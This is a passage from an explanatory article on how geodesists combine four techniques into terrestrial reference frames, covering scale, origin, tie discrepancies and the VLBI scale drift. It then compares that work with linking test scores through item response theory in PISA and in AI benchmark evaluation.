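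ITRF2020 was also the first frame for which all four techniques provided independent scales. GNSS had lacked an independent scale because its scale depends on exactly where in a satellite's antenna the signals originate. Once the European GNSS Service Centre published calibrations for the Galileo satellites, analysts could use them to correct the corresponding positions for GPS and its Russian counterpart, GLONASS.

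| Technique | Scale relative to ITRF2020 in 2015 | Equivalent at the Earth's surface | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLR | −0.075 ppb | −0.5 mm | 0.000 ppb a year |
| VLBI | 0.075 ppb | 0.5 mm | 0.000 ppb a year |
| GNSS | 0.682 ppb | 4.3 mm | 0.018 ppb a year |
| DORIS | 1.386 ppb | 8.8 mm | 0.028 ppb a year |

Altamimi and colleagues left out GNSS and DORIS because their offsets and drifts were large compared with the difference between SLR and VLBI. An equal average of all four would have put every station 3.3 mm farther from the Earth's centre. Their decision is reasonable because SLR, which times laser pulses to satellites, and VLBI, which points radio telescopes at quasars, share few sources of error. But it depends on agreement between two techniques, and nobody had identified an error in GNSS that would explain its different scale.

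**Orientation.** Averaged over 131 stations at 105 sites, ITRF2020 has no rotation or rotation rate relative to ITRF2014. The analysts chose stations that were well spread over the globe, represented as many techniques as possible and had similar coordinates in both frames. According to DGFI-TUM's *DTRF2020-u2023 Datum Realization*, the orientation matches a system that the Bureau International de l'Heure, the former international time bureau in Paris, used in 1984.

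Orientation therefore didn't change between ITRF2014 and ITRF2020, but scale changed by 0.42 ppb. The scale change alone raised every station's height by 2.7 mm, although the ground had not moved.

### Three centres, one set of data

The IERS has three combination centres. The French mapping agency IGN produces the ITRF, DGFI-TUM in Munich produces the DTRF, and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) produces the JTRF. Barnéoud, Rebischung and colleagues (2025), in *A comparison of ITRF2020, DTRF2020 and JTRF2020*, note that all three centres start from the same reprocessed data. The centres differ in how they describe the motion of stations, connect the techniques, and define origin and scale.

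| | ITRF2020 | DTRF2020 | JTRF2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | SLR, long-term | SLR, long-term | SLR, followed closely over time |
| Scale | SLR and VLBI, selected data | VLBI and GNSS, all data | SLR and VLBI |
| Orientation | from ITRF2014, through 131 stations | from DTRF2014, through 75 GNSS stations | through GNSS and VLBI stations |
| Form | positions, velocities and seasonal terms | positions and velocities, with corrections for the weight of air and water | daily positions |

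JPL's *JTRF2020 Solution* describes a frame made of daily positions for 931 stations. The frame's scale can also vary over time. *An Insight on Scale Definition in JTRF2020* (Abbondanza, Chin and colleagues, 2023) treats the scale difference between VLBI and SLR as changing, whereas IGN requires a constant average.

The German centre differs most from IGN on scale. DGFI-TUM's *datum realization* reports that the VLBI and GNSS scales agree to within 0.25 mm at the start of 2010, and that SLR differs from both by about 2.2 mm. So DGFI-TUM used only VLBI and GNSS for the scale, to keep the difference "visible" for further study. Seitz, Bloßfeld and colleagues add in *DTRF2020* that excluding SLR involves "no decision" about which technique is right.

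GNSS is therefore the outlier in IGN's results, whereas DGFI-TUM's outlier is SLR. IGN's figures imply that the GNSS scale exceeded the VLBI scale by about 3.3 mm in 2010, over ten times DGFI-TUM's figure. Different datums can't explain this discrepancy, because a change of datum affects all techniques equally. The VLBI sessions that IGN dropped probably explain some of it, since restoring them would widen IGN's gap between SLR and VLBI from 1 mm to about 2 mm in 2015. The rest presumably comes from how the two centres select and weight their ties and model the stations' motion.

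The published frames show the same pattern. Tamaryan, Dach and Jäggi (2026), in *Assessing the Long-Term Stability of the Recent ITRF2020 Solutions*, took weekly coordinates for 1995–2020 from each frame and fitted Helmert transformations between them, separately for each technique. These are the average differences in scale, regardless of sign, in millimetres at the Earth's surface:

| Frames compared | GNSS | VLBI | SLR |
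|---|---|---|---|
| ITRF2020 and DTRF2020 | 3.49 | 1.35 | 2.14 |
| DTRF2020 and JTRF2020 | 3.65 | 1.41 | 1.35 |
| ITRF2020 and JTRF2020 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

The French and American frames agree closely even though the two centres use different software and describe motion differently, which suggests that neither of these matters much for scale. Two frames that differed only in datum would show the same number for every technique. ITRF2020 and DTRF2020 don't, and Tamaryan and colleagues leave the 2.1 mm discrepancy between GNSS and VLBI as an open question. (The SLR values need some caution. Since ITRF2020 and JTRF2020 are almost identical, the first two rows should nearly match, but for SLR they differ by 0.8 mm.)

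All three centres take the origin from SLR, but it still differs between their frames for users of the other techniques. Seitz and colleagues compared a preliminary DTRF2020 with ITRF2020 and found that the origins agreed to 0.3 mm along each axis for SLR stations, but differed by about 2 mm along two axes for GNSS stations and by about 3 mm along all three for VLBI stations. VLBI stations are linked to the SLR origin only through the ties, so treating the ties differently shifts the origin slightly for those stations.

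The DORIS data don't help decide between the frames. IDS (2023) found that ITRF2020 and DTRF2020 performed similarly in all three directions, and attributed most of the difference in DORIS scale to the centres' different definitions.

A constant difference of 3 mm does little harm to sea-level measurements, because it cancels when an analyst subtracts an earlier height from a later one in the same frame. A drift remains after the subtraction, and in the preliminary comparison the scales of the two frames drifted apart by about 0.1 mm a year for GNSS, SLR and VLBI. That is a fortieth of the rate of sea-level rise, but it is as large as the 0.1 mm a year that Altamimi and colleagues give as the scientific requirement for the frame's stability.

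### Yearly updates on the same datum

IGN released the first update of ITRF2020, u2023, in December 2024 and the second, u2024, in September 2025. Altamimi, Rebischung and colleagues expected a third during 2026 (*ITRF2020 Updates and Future Perspectives*, 2026). If the analysts reapplied internal constraints for each update, the extra SLR and VLBI data would shift the origin and scale slightly, which would change every coordinate in the frame.

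The ITRF2020 updates use minimum constraints instead, with 42 conditions that align each update to the original. Seven conditions apply to positions and seven to velocities. The other 28 apply to the four seasonal terms (a cosine and a sine for each of the two periods), seven per term, so that the network as a whole has no seasonal shift, rotation or change of scale relative to the original.

The transformation parameters between ITRF2020 and its updates are therefore all zero. In *Switch to IGc20 reference frame*, the IGS, the international service for GNSS, tells users to treat its version of u2024 as an update to individual station coordinates rather than a completely new frame.

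This alignment also allows a test of the datum. In the original ITRF2020, SLR's average shift is zero by construction, so it doesn't measure accuracy. In the updates, SLR and VLBI can depart from the frame's origin and scale, and Altamimi and colleagues use the departures to estimate uncertainty. Their estimates are about 1 mm and 0.1 mm a year for the origin, and about 1 mm with no drift for the scale. These figures show how stable the datum is when new data arrive, but an error present in both the old and the new data would not affect them.

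The drawback is that an error in the original datum persists. If the 2020 origin is 3 mm from the true centre of mass, every update will have the same error. For its own update, DGFI-TUM instead redetermined the origin from the full SLR series and the scale from the full GNSS and VLBI series, according to *DTRF2020-u2023 release* (Seitz, 2025). This lets new data correct the datum, but users may then see small changes that are not caused by ground motion.

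The choice may matter more for the planned u2025 update, because the VLBI service is reprocessing all its observations for it (Soja, Kehm and colleagues, 2026, *The Full Reprocessing Effort for the ITRF2020-u2025 Update by the IVS*). If the new analysis changes the VLBI scale, IGN's 42 conditions will keep that change out of the frame, and it will appear as an offset between VLBI and the frame.

Individual station positions can still shift between updates, because the conditions apply only to the network as a whole. In *ITRF2020-u2024*, Moreaux (2025) compared the positions of DORIS stations in the first two updates. From 1993 to 2023, the median difference was 0.8 mm and the largest was 30 mm. The median rose to 3.3 mm for 2024 and 2025. The u2023 update uses data only up to the start of 2024, so its later positions are extrapolations.

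## How do geodesists find a bad tie or a drifting technique?

At any co-location site, geodesists can compare the surveyed tie with the same vector computed from the two techniques' coordinates. The difference, called the tie discrepancy, would be zero if the survey and both techniques were perfect.

Most ties in ITRF2020 miss by more than 5 mm. Altamimi and colleagues counted how many of the ties between GNSS and the other techniques do better than that:

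| Ties from GNSS to | Ties in ITRF2020 | Within 5 mm in ITRF2020 | Within 5 mm in ITRF2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLBI | 77 | 50% | 45% |
| SLR | 53 | 36% | 29% |
| DORIS | 123 | 32% | 22% |

Survey errors of the expected size can't explain these figures. If the surveys had random errors of 2 mm in each direction and the techniques' coordinates were perfect, at least 90% of the ties would agree within 5 mm. So either the techniques' coordinates are several millimetres off at many sites, or the surveys are less accurate than the surveyors believe. For DORIS, the coordinates are more likely to be the problem. DORIS ties agree worst, even though a DORIS antenna is one of the easier instruments to survey, because a painted ring marks its reference point.

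A minority of very bad ties also makes the overall figures worse. *Evaluation of the ITRF2020-u2024 by the IDS Combination Center* (Moreaux, 2025) compared 124 DORIS ties with the latest update of the frame. The median discrepancy was 6.0 mm and the largest was 28.9 mm. The root mean square, an average that gives extra weight to large values, was 10.7 mm. With the same median, it would be only about 6.8 mm if all the ties were equally good and their errors random.

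### Why the tie loses weight and not the technique

Analysts judge how serious a discrepancy is by dividing it by its uncertainty, which gives the normalised residual. A 9 mm discrepancy has a residual of 4.5 if the uncertainty is 2 mm, but only 1.5 if it is 6 mm. For ITRF2020, analysts set the limit at 3, separately for east, north and height. Random errors exceed that limit about once in 370 times. The 253 ties between GNSS and the other techniques have 759 components, so about two of them should fail by chance.

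The test depends on realistic uncertainties, which is one reason for the 2 mm floor. Without the floor, a tie with a reported uncertainty of 0.3 mm could fail the test over a misfit of 1 mm, and it would have 44 times as much weight in the combination as a tie with an uncertainty of 2 mm.

When a tie fails, the analysts keep it but give it less weight. In an invented example, a tie with an uncertainty of 2 mm misses by 8 mm in height, so its normalised residual (the misfit divided by the uncertainty) is 4. The analysts double the uncertainty to 4 mm, which cuts the tie's weight to a quarter, and run the combination again. The tie now has less influence on the coordinates, so the misfit grows, say to 10 mm, but the normalised residual falls to 2.5 and the tie passes. Altamimi and colleagues repeated this until no normalised residual exceeded 3 for any component of any tie or any technique's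 coordinates. The discrepancies remain, and the ITRF website lists them all.

A failed test doesn't show whether the survey or one of the techniques is at fault. The analysts still chose to down-weight the tie, as they had for earlier frames, mainly to keep the frame as consistent as possible with each technique's own results. There is a good case for this, because a station's coordinates usually rest on years of observations, while a tie may rest on a single survey. But if the technique is at fault, down-weighting the tie reduces the influence of a correct survey and leaves the technique's error in the frame.

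The analysts made an exception where many ties failed together. The DORIS data suggested enlarging that technique's uncertainties by a factor of 2 to allow for persistent noise, but they used 5 because smaller factors left too many DORIS sites over the limit. In effect, they attributed the misfits to DORIS rather than to dozens of separate surveys. Polar motion also links the techniques. When the analysts added it to the combination, the misfits of some SLR and VLBI stations grew by up to 4 mm, so they down-weighted the polar motion from SLR and VLBI by a factor of 2.

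At a site with three instruments, the pattern of discrepancies can help locate the fault. If the ties from a GNSS antenna to a radio telescope and a laser telescope are both off by 5 mm in the same direction, but the tie between the two telescopes fits, the antenna is the most likely source of the error. With only two instruments, analysts can't isolate the fault this way, so they need another survey or a record of what happened at the site.

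### Jumps in the station records

Altamimi and colleagues found the 2,939 breaks in the GNSS records by eye, which still tends to work better than automated methods. Equipment caused about half of the breaks. For each station, they fitted a curve made up of steady motion, seasonal motion and any slow movement after earthquakes. They then added breaks until they could see no jump or change of trend in the differences between the curve and the data. They used station logs and a list of predicted earthquake displacements to help match breaks to causes.

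The other techniques' records contain far fewer breaks:

| Technique | Breaks in position | Due to earthquakes | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORIS | 86 | 37 | 49 |
| SLR | 41 | 29 | 12 |
| VLBI | 50 | 46 | 4 |

Four is a suspiciously small number for 154 VLBI stations and 41 years. Radio telescopes are heavy machines whose gears, bearings, rails and foundations wear out, and repairs can move the reference point. But most telescopes observe far less often than a GNSS antenna, which records continuously, so a jump of a few millimetres is harder to see. (AI evaluators face a similar difficulty if somebody updates a grader or a harness without recording the date, though this parallel is an inference.)

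### The VLBI scale drift

Each VLBI session in the combination has its own scale parameter. If VLBI's scale is steady, these parameters scatter around a flat line. Altamimi and colleagues noticed that the parameters rose after about 2014, as if the Earth were slowly growing.

To date the start of the drift, they ran eight test combinations with different starting dates between 2012 and 2021. A start in late 2013 gave the best agreement between the VLBI and SLR scales, so they used only earlier VLBI sessions to define the frame's scale. They said the cause of the drift was unclear. Because they chose the date that gave the best agreement, the 0.15 ppb agreement between the two scales is partly a result of that choice.

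In *Exploring reasons for the ITRF2020 VLBI scale drift*, Ishigaki, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis with the same software but only VLBI data, and measured a drift of 0.50 ± 0.07 mm a year at the Earth's surface. That is five times the 0.1 mm a year that scientists want from the frame. By the end of 2020, the drift had added up to about 3.6 mm.

Such a drift may come from errors in the frame's predicted telescope positions rather than from VLBI's measurements of length. The predictions usually assume that each telescope moves in a straight line at constant speed. Suppose that six telescopes take part in a session and one stands 3 mm higher than predicted. The average excess height is 0.5 mm, and a fit that adjusts the scale will treat roughly that much as growth of the whole network. The real fit also adjusts shifts and rotations, which absorb part of the error. Most VLBI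 sessions involve between three and nine stations, so one badly modelled telescope can substantially affect the estimated scale.

To find out which telescopes were responsible, Ishigaki and colleagues held the scale fixed, so that any excess would appear in the heights of individual telescopes. They looked at 18 telescopes with long records and found that six had risen by more than 0.5 mm a year relative to the frame since late 2013: Ny-Ålesund on Svalbard, Wettzell, Onsala in Sweden, Matera in Italy, Tsukuba in Japan and Zelenchukskaya in Russia.

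The ground at Ny-Ålesund is still rebounding steadily from the loss of ice long ago, and present-day melting adds an uplift that varies over time. ITRF2020 models the height of the VLBI telescope there as one straight line, rising 7.92 mm a year. For a GNSS antenna at the same observatory, it uses three lines, the last rising 10.16 mm a year from August 2016. If the telescope moved with the antenna, it was nearly 10 mm above its predicted height by the end of 2020. The telescope had taken part in about a third of all VLBI sessions, so an error in its height would affect much of the record.

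When the researchers assigned the antenna's three velocities to the telescope, the drift fell from 0.50 to 0.31 mm a year. They also estimated the three velocities from the VLBI data and got 6.3, 7.4 and 8.6 mm a year. These estimates confirm that the uplift accelerated, although the last is 1.5 mm a year below the GNSS value.

In a separate test, the researchers searched the observatories' published reports for events that might have moved the six telescopes, and found 13. For example, engineers replaced a gearbox at Ny-Ålesund in 2013 and the entire rail under the Matera telescope in 2015. At Zelenchukskaya, the track and foundation had sagged by 2–3 mm before heavy repairs in 2020. They allowed each telescope's position to jump at these dates but kept its velocity constant.

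| Change to the ITRF2020 analysis | VLBI scale drift after late 2013 (mm a year, ± 0.07) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Three velocities for Ny-Ålesund | 0.31 |
| Breaks at Ny-Ålesund only | 0.26 |
| Breaks at Onsala only | 0.45 |
| Breaks at Zelenchukskaya only | 0.46 |
| Breaks at Matera only | 0.48 |
| Breaks at Wettzell only | 0.49 |
| Breaks at Tsukuba only | 0.49 |
| Breaks at all six | 0.15 |

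Adding the reductions from the two tests together would be wrong. A gear at Ny-Ålesund broke in July 2016, weeks before the GNSS antenna's velocity changed, so a jump at that date can absorb some of the uplift from melting ice. Ishigaki and colleagues suggest this is why the breaks at Ny-Ålesund had such a large effect.

The researchers chose telescopes that seemed to be rising and then gave the model extra freedom to fit their heights. This would probably have reduced the drift even if some of the repairs had moved nothing. Trying the same number of breaks at random dates would show how large this effect is. The researchers don't claim that the 13 events caused the drift, and they say that geodesists should add a break only where an event has a clear and significant effect on the station's record.

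The researchers had more success in ruling out causes. Starting from a different VLBI solution, with a drift of 0.60 mm a year, they changed one model at a time, including the corrections for sagging and thermal expansion of telescopes, the weight of air and water on the crust, and the positions of the quasars. In all nine variants the drift stayed between 0.50 and 0.67 mm a year. Leaving out thermal expansion made the scale vary with the seasons but hardly changed the drift. The test of sagging is less conclusive, because nobody has measured how most of the telescopes deform.

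### Checks by other groups

The case for Ny-Ålesund is stronger because a group in Vienna reached a similar result with different software. In *The VLBI Scale Drift*, Kern, Krásná and colleagues (2025) first found a drift of 1.1 mm a year relative to a frame they had computed from VLBI alone. When they added breaks for the Ny-Ålesund telescope at dates taken from the GNSS antennas there, the drift fell to 0.5 mm a year, which they judged not significant.

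The German frame, DTRF2020, uses the same observations as ITRF2020 but shows no VLBI scale drift after 2013. Unlike ITRF2020, it includes an extra break for Ny-Ålesund in October 2017 and corrects for the weight of air, oceans and groundwater. In the Vienna calculations, the extra break alone reduced the drift from 1.1 to 0.6 mm a year, while the full set of weight corrections reduced it only to 1.0. The break is therefore the better explanation for the difference between the frames.

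In a 2022 master's thesis that Ishigaki and colleagues discuss, Lindé got a conflicting result by removing telescopes from the analysis instead of remodelling them. Removing those at Sejong in South Korea and Yebes in Spain reduced the drift, but removing Ny-Ålesund had nearly the opposite effect. Ishigaki and colleagues reply that removing such a frequent participant may destabilise the network. This is plausible, since removing a telescope also removes its good data, but it doesn't establish how much of the drift comes from Ny-Ålesund.

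### What happened after 2020

Melting ice and old repairs do not explain everything. In *VLBI-scale of the ITRF2020-u2023*, le Bail, Ishigaki and colleagues (2025) examined the first update of the frame and found that the scale behaved quite differently from 2021 to 2024 than in the seven years before. The corrections for Ny-Ålesund and the station events, which should also have worked on the newer data, had no effect on it. Kern and colleagues likewise found that the drift did not continue after 2021.

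The change might have come from data processing or archive errors rather than from the telescopes. For the update, the VLBI analysts processed the three new years separately from the older data, so a difference in processing could look like a change in scale. They had also found errors in the archive. Soja and colleagues mention inconsistent station names and faulty corrections for the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper atmosphere, which delays radio waves by an amount that depends on their frequency. Software had calculated the effective frequencies of some observations without properly allowing for the width of the channels. The worst period was from 2022 onwards.

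Because of these problems, the VLBI service decided to reprocess all its data since 1979 for the u2025 update. Fifteen analysis centres took part, and the service submitted a test solution in April 2026. Soja and colleagues report that the solution's preliminary scale drift from late 2013 to the end of 2025 is 0.05 ± 0.04 mm a year.

The drift has almost disappeared, but it isn't clear why. The new figure covers twelve years instead of seven, including several in which there was no drift. The analysts also compared the new solution with u2024, whereas the original drift was relative to ITRF2020. The updates include revised breaks for several telescopes, among them Ny-Ålesund. Better station models, corrected data and a longer record could each have contributed. To separate their effects, someone would have to run the new data with the old breaks and the old data with the new ones.

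The reprocessing also revealed a new discrepancy within VLBI. The scale from the traditional telescopes matches u2024 on average. Newer telescopes, which receive a broader range of frequencies, give a scale 0.8 ppb larger, or about 5 mm at the Earth's surface. Sessions at a higher frequency, which the service included for the first time, give a scale 1.7 ppb smaller. Each of these two groups has only a few hundred sessions, compared with about 7,500 traditional ones, so they have little influence on the frame for now.

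Ny-Ålesund also still needs attention. Moreaux reports that u2024 has a new break there in August 2024, which changes the DORIS beacon's height by 13 mm. The cause is unknown, but Svalbard's ice melted unusually fast that summer.

Geodesists could have found at least part of the original problem sooner, since the GNSS antenna at Ny-Ålesund had recorded the faster uplift. They depend on written records to identify repairs, but Ishigaki and colleagues describe these records as often poor. The VLBI service is now setting up an online logbook where station staff will record such events, and a list of recommended data breaks for analysts to use.

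### How precise must ties be, and where?

Real data can't easily show how good the ties need to be, because nobody knows the true coordinates. Glaser, König and colleagues (2017) therefore simulated seven years of VLBI and SLR observations in *A Global Terrestrial Reference Frame from simulated VLBI and SLR data* and joined the two techniques with different sets of ties. The datum passed best from one technique to the other when the ties were precise to 1 mm or better. In ITRF2020, every tie has an assumed uncertainty of at least 2 mm.

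The simulations also suggest that the location of ties matters as well as their number. Solutions that lacked shared sites in the southern hemisphere differed by 9 mm in shift and rotation from the solution with all available ties. The earlier one-dimensional example shows why. If the two shared sites are at 0 and 5,000 km, an error of 1 mm at the second changes the scale by 0.2 ppb and doesn't affect the shift. If they are at 4,000 and 5,000 km, the same error changes the scale by 1 ppb and the shift by 4 mm. Ties that are close together can agree well with one another and still leave positions on the other side of the world poorly determined.

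Adding a simulated telescope in Tahiti to the VLBI network improved station positions by 13%, and adding one in Nigeria improved them by 12%. Polar motion can partly replace local ties, since pole coordinates transferred the datum with millimetre accuracy in the simulations. But even with all the Earth rotation data, the researchers couldn't adequately transfer the rotation around the polar axis from VLBI to SLR.

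These results probably overstate the difficulty in one respect, because the study joined VLBI and SLR without GNSS as a hub. They may understate it in another, because a simulation contains only the errors its designers put in. Real data can contain errors that nobody anticipated, such as the broken gear at Ny-Ålesund, which the model for ITRF2020 did not include.

### Ties in space

The European Space Agency (ESA) plans to avoid some of these problems with a satellite called Genesis, which will carry equipment for all four techniques. It will have GNSS and DORIS receivers, a reflector for laser pulses and a transmitter that radio telescopes can observe in place of a quasar. The goal, according to ESA's *Genesis satellite* (2026), is a frame accurate to 1 mm and stable to 0.1 mm a year over the long term.

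The vectors between the instruments on board Genesis serve as the ties. If laser stations and the GNSS receiver both determine the satellite's orbit, and the laser orbit is 3 mm higher after allowing for the known distance between the reflector and the GNSS antenna, the two techniques disagree by 3 mm, regardless of the local ground surveys. Genesis could therefore provide the independent check now missing at sites where a survey and two techniques conflict. Every station that observes the satellite, including those in the southern hemisphere with no other instrument nearby, would share the same few ties.

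But stations that share a tie also share its errors. Independent errors in 253 surveys partly cancel, whereas a 2 mm error on board the satellite would affect every station's link in the same way. The satellite's design reflects this concern. According to Gidlund, Fusco and colleagues (2026), in *An update on Genesis Mission Status*, it will have no moving parts and no propulsion, and the instruments will sit on a carbon-fibre structure that changes shape very little with temperature. Engineers have to determine the positions of the centre of mass, each instrument and the point in each antenna from which the signals effectively come, and how these positions vary with temperature, frequency and age. Surveyors face much the same problem with a telescope, but they can measure it again later.

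Genesis is still on the drawing board. It passed its preliminary design review in December 2025, and ESA's *Let there be design* (2026) expected the critical design review, which settles the details, to start towards the end of 2026. In June 2026 Gidlund and colleagues gave 2029 as the launch year, with an orbit 6,000 km up and two years of operation that ESA could extend to five. (A much smaller satellite with a related purpose is already in orbit: SatNews' *NASA and ISISPACE Deploy GRITSS CubeSat to Advance Orbital Reference Frame Precision* (2026) reported its deployment in July.)

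The mission's length matters for the stability goal. If Genesis determined the frame's scale to 1 mm at the start and again at the end, with independent errors, the drift would be uncertain by 0.7 mm a year after two years and by about 0.3 mm a year after five. Even five years would be too short to measure a drift of 0.1 mm a year in this simple way, so the mission will have to contribute mainly by correcting constant errors in the techniques, whose records go back decades. Scientists have nevertheless asked for a longer mission, and ESA's *Better, stronger, tougher, longer* announced an upgraded design that should last for the longer end of the planned lifetime.

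## How can tests with no physical unit be linked?

All four geodetic techniques measure in metres, so their scales differ by only about one part in a billion. The units of two tests can easily differ by 20%, and neither unit means anything outside its own test. Examiners still convert scores between tests routinely. They do it roughly as geodesists do, by finding something that both tests have measured. (The parallel with co-location is an inference.)

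### Shared tasks and shared test-takers

If class A averages 80% on one exam and class B averages 60% on another, class A may be better, or its exam may have been easier. We can't tell which from the two percentages alone.

One solution is to put some of the same questions, called anchor tasks, in both exams. If both classes get 70% of the anchor tasks right, they are about equally good, and the 20-point gap must come from the other questions. *Fair Grading Algorithms for Randomized Exams* (2023) counts a method based on this design among the most popular ways of linking exams.

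The other solution is to give both exams to the same people. If they average 80% on the first exam and 60% on the second, the second is harder for them. This method is awkward with human test-takers, who get tired and learn from the first exam. It suits AI models better, because an evaluator can run an unchanged model on any number of tests without anything carrying over from one to the next.

In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) used AI models as shared test-takers to link benchmark tasks. Estimating the difficulty of thousands of tasks at once would have taken too much computing, so they divided the tasks into subsets of at least 100 and analysed each subset separately, which produced several unrelated scales. Every model had answered every task, so they could use the models to join the scales.

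A shared task or test-taker corresponds to a co-location site, but neither design has an equivalent of the local tie. An analyst who uses an anchor task doesn't measure the offset but assumes it is zero, meaning that the task is equally hard in both exams for people of the same ability.

### One scale for ability and difficulty

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that place test-takers and tasks on the same scale. These models make different versions of the SAT and GRE, two American admissions tests, comparable. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) also uses them in its Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which tests 15-year-olds around the world, because the students don't all answer the same questions.

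The two-parameter model gives the probability P that a test-taker gets a task right:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

- θ is the test-taker's ability.
- b is the task's difficulty. If ability equals difficulty, P is 50%.
- a is the task's discrimination, which describes how steeply P rises with ability.

For a task with a discrimination of 1, test-takers whose ability is one unit above the difficulty succeed 73% of the time, and those one unit below it succeed 27% of the time. With a discrimination of 2, the rates are 88% and 12%. Li and colleagues add a third parameter to allow for weak models that get a task right for unintended reasons.

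Rearranging the formula gives

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a(θ − b)

The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, which rises in a straight line with ability, unlike the success rate. If the discrimination is 1, the success rate is 50% when ability equals the difficulty, and 73%, 88% and 95% when ability is one, two and three units above it. The first unit adds 23 percentage points and the third adds 7. This is one reason a gap of 5 percentage points between two safety scores can mean different things near 50% and near 2%.

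In a safety test, a "right" answer could be a safe response. Then θ would describe how strongly the model tends to behave safely, and b would describe how hard it is to behave safely on the task.

Only the difference between θ and b affects the answers. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes nothing. The unit is free too, because an analyst can double all abilities and difficulties and halve all discriminations. In general, the probabilities stay the same under

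θ* = Aθ + B, b* = Ab + B, a* = a / A

for any positive A and any B. For example, a test-taker with an ability of 0.5 has a 65% chance on a task with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1.2. If A = 1.2 and B = 0.7, the three numbers become 1.3, 0.7 and 1, and the chance is still 65%. However many people take the test, their answers can't determine A and B. It is the freedom of the datum again, with two numbers to choose instead of seven.

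According to OECD's *Annex A1. The construction of reporting scales and of indices*, OECD fixed PISA's scale by setting the average ability of students across OECD countries at 500 and the standard deviation at 100. It did this once for each subject, in 2000 for reading, 2003 for mathematics and 2006 for science. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) lists standards set by experts as another way to define scores, alongside relative standing in a group. For AI safety, a scale based on relative standing would describe a model as safer than the average model of some year, while one based on expert standards would describe it as safe enough for some purpose.

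OECD has kept its original zero and unit ever since. In 2025 the averages were 482 in science, 463 in mathematics and 461 in reading. If OECD had reset the average to 500 in every round, the decline would have disappeared from the scores. (The comparison with 500 is only rough, because OECD has gained members in the meantime.)

### A worked link

Suppose two tests share three anchor tasks, and analysts have estimated task difficulties separately for each test. All the numbers are invented, and the last column is for a variation discussed below.

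| Anchor task | Difficulty on scale 1 | Difficulty on scale 2 | Scale 2 after a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Middle | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Hardest | 1 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Mean | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.57 |

The mean-sigma method chooses A and B so that the anchor tasks have the same mean and the same standard deviation after conversion:

A = (standard deviation on scale 2) / (standard deviation on scale 1) = 0.98 / 0.82 = 1.2

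B = (mean on scale 2) − A × (mean on scale 1) = 0.7 − 1.2 × 0 = 0.7

The conversion is therefore b₂ = 1.2·b₁ + 0.7, which fits all three tasks exactly. Abilities convert the same way, so an ability of 0.5 on scale 1 becomes 1.2 × 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.3 on scale 2. If the tests shared test-takers instead of tasks, an analyst would compare the abilities of those people or models on both scales. Li and colleagues used mean-sigma conversions for their subsets.

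Suppose the answer to the hardest task leaks before the second test. More people get it right, and its difficulty on scale 2 falls from 1.9 to 0.7. The slope A drops to 0.69 and B to 0.3, so the same ability of 0.5 now converts to 0.65 instead of 1.3. For a task on scale 2 with a difficulty of 1.3 and a discrimination of 1, the predicted chance of success would fall from 50% to 34%.

The error grows with ability. An ability of −1 becomes −0.39 instead of −0.5, which hardly matters, but an ability of 2 becomes 1.69 instead of 3.1. In a test of dangerous capabilities, this leak would distort the results most for the strongest models, which are the ones evaluators worry about.

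As with the faulty site in the one-dimensional example, the analyst can't tell from the misfits which task has changed. The largest misfit, 0.40, belongs to the middle task, which hasn't changed. Leaving out one task at a time doesn't help much either, because the remaining two always fit a straight line perfectly. The analyst needs more anchor tasks or has to know about the leak.

International surveys use far more than three common tasks. According to *Estimating Linking Error in PIRLS*, PIRLS, a survey of children's reading, and TIMSS, a survey of mathematics and science, require each round to share 60% of its tasks with the next. The 2007 and 2011 rounds of TIMSS shared 126 eighth-grade mathematics tasks.

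Analysts can also use better methods than mean-sigma, which uses only the difficulties. Haebara linking compares the whole curve of P against ability for each shared task and chooses the A and B that bring the curves from the two tests closest together. Robitzsch developed versions of it for data in which some tasks function differently between groups, and they outperformed the existing versions in a simulation. Different linking functions could give noticeably different country averages when applied to PISA data, so the choice of method adds uncertainty even if everybody uses the same answers.

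### Tasks that are harder for some groups

A task shows differential item functioning if it is harder for one group than for another at equal ability. For example, a mathematics question might have a difficulty of 0 in English and 0.5 in a clumsy translation. If its discrimination is 1, students with an ability of 0 get it right 50% of the time in English and 38% of the time in translation. A lower success rate in one group is not enough to establish differential item functioning, because the other group may be better at mathematics. Analysts have to compare students who did equally well on the other questions, or use a model that accounts for ability.

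*Statistical Inference for Covariate-Adjusted and Interpretable Generalized Factor Model* (2024) looked for such effects in PISA 2018 data from Taipei. Each student had seen only a few of the questions, so 86% of the student-by-question table was empty. The analysis still found a statistically significant effect of gender for ten questions. Language and culture can matter as well. The OECD checks translations and tries out the questions in every country beforehand, but the *PISA 2025 national report for England* still advises caution when comparing countries that speak different languages.

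AI models could differ in similar ways. A task may be easier for one developer's models because their training data included the solution, or because the harness uses a tool format that those models were trained to use.

This kind of analysis can detect only effects that differ between tasks. If a bad translation made every question harder by 0.5, the students' answers would look the same as if their ability were 0.5 lower. Likewise, if a harness handicaps one developer's model equally on every task, no analysis of the results from that harness can distinguish the handicap from lower ability.

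### Anchor drift and linking error in PISA

A task can also become easier or harder over time, which is called anchor drift. Leaks can cause it, and so can changes in what schools teach.

Of the 234 mathematics tasks in PISA 2022, 74 had appeared in earlier rounds. OECD first fixed the difficulty and discrimination of these older tasks at their 2018 values and estimated the new tasks' values freely. It then checked whether the fixed values still fitted each group's answers, and released some of them where they didn't. A released task still helps to measure ability but no longer links that group's results to the earlier round. The procedure resembles the treatment of bad ties in ITRF2020, except that geodesists reduce a tie's weight instead of cutting the link. The risk is also similar, because an analyst may mistake students' real improvement at one kind of question for drift and remove it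 from the trend.

PISA gives some students easier or harder questions depending on their earlier answers. If it did this for every student, mainly strong students would see the hardest questions, which would make it difficult to estimate how success on them depends on ability. OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* (2023) explains that PISA assigned 25% of students at random to a non-adaptive version of the mathematics test, so that students of widely varying ability answered the questions.

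Linking error is the uncertainty that the link adds when somebody compares results across tests. If the errors are independent, the uncertainty of a change between two rounds is

√(s₁² + s₂² + L²)

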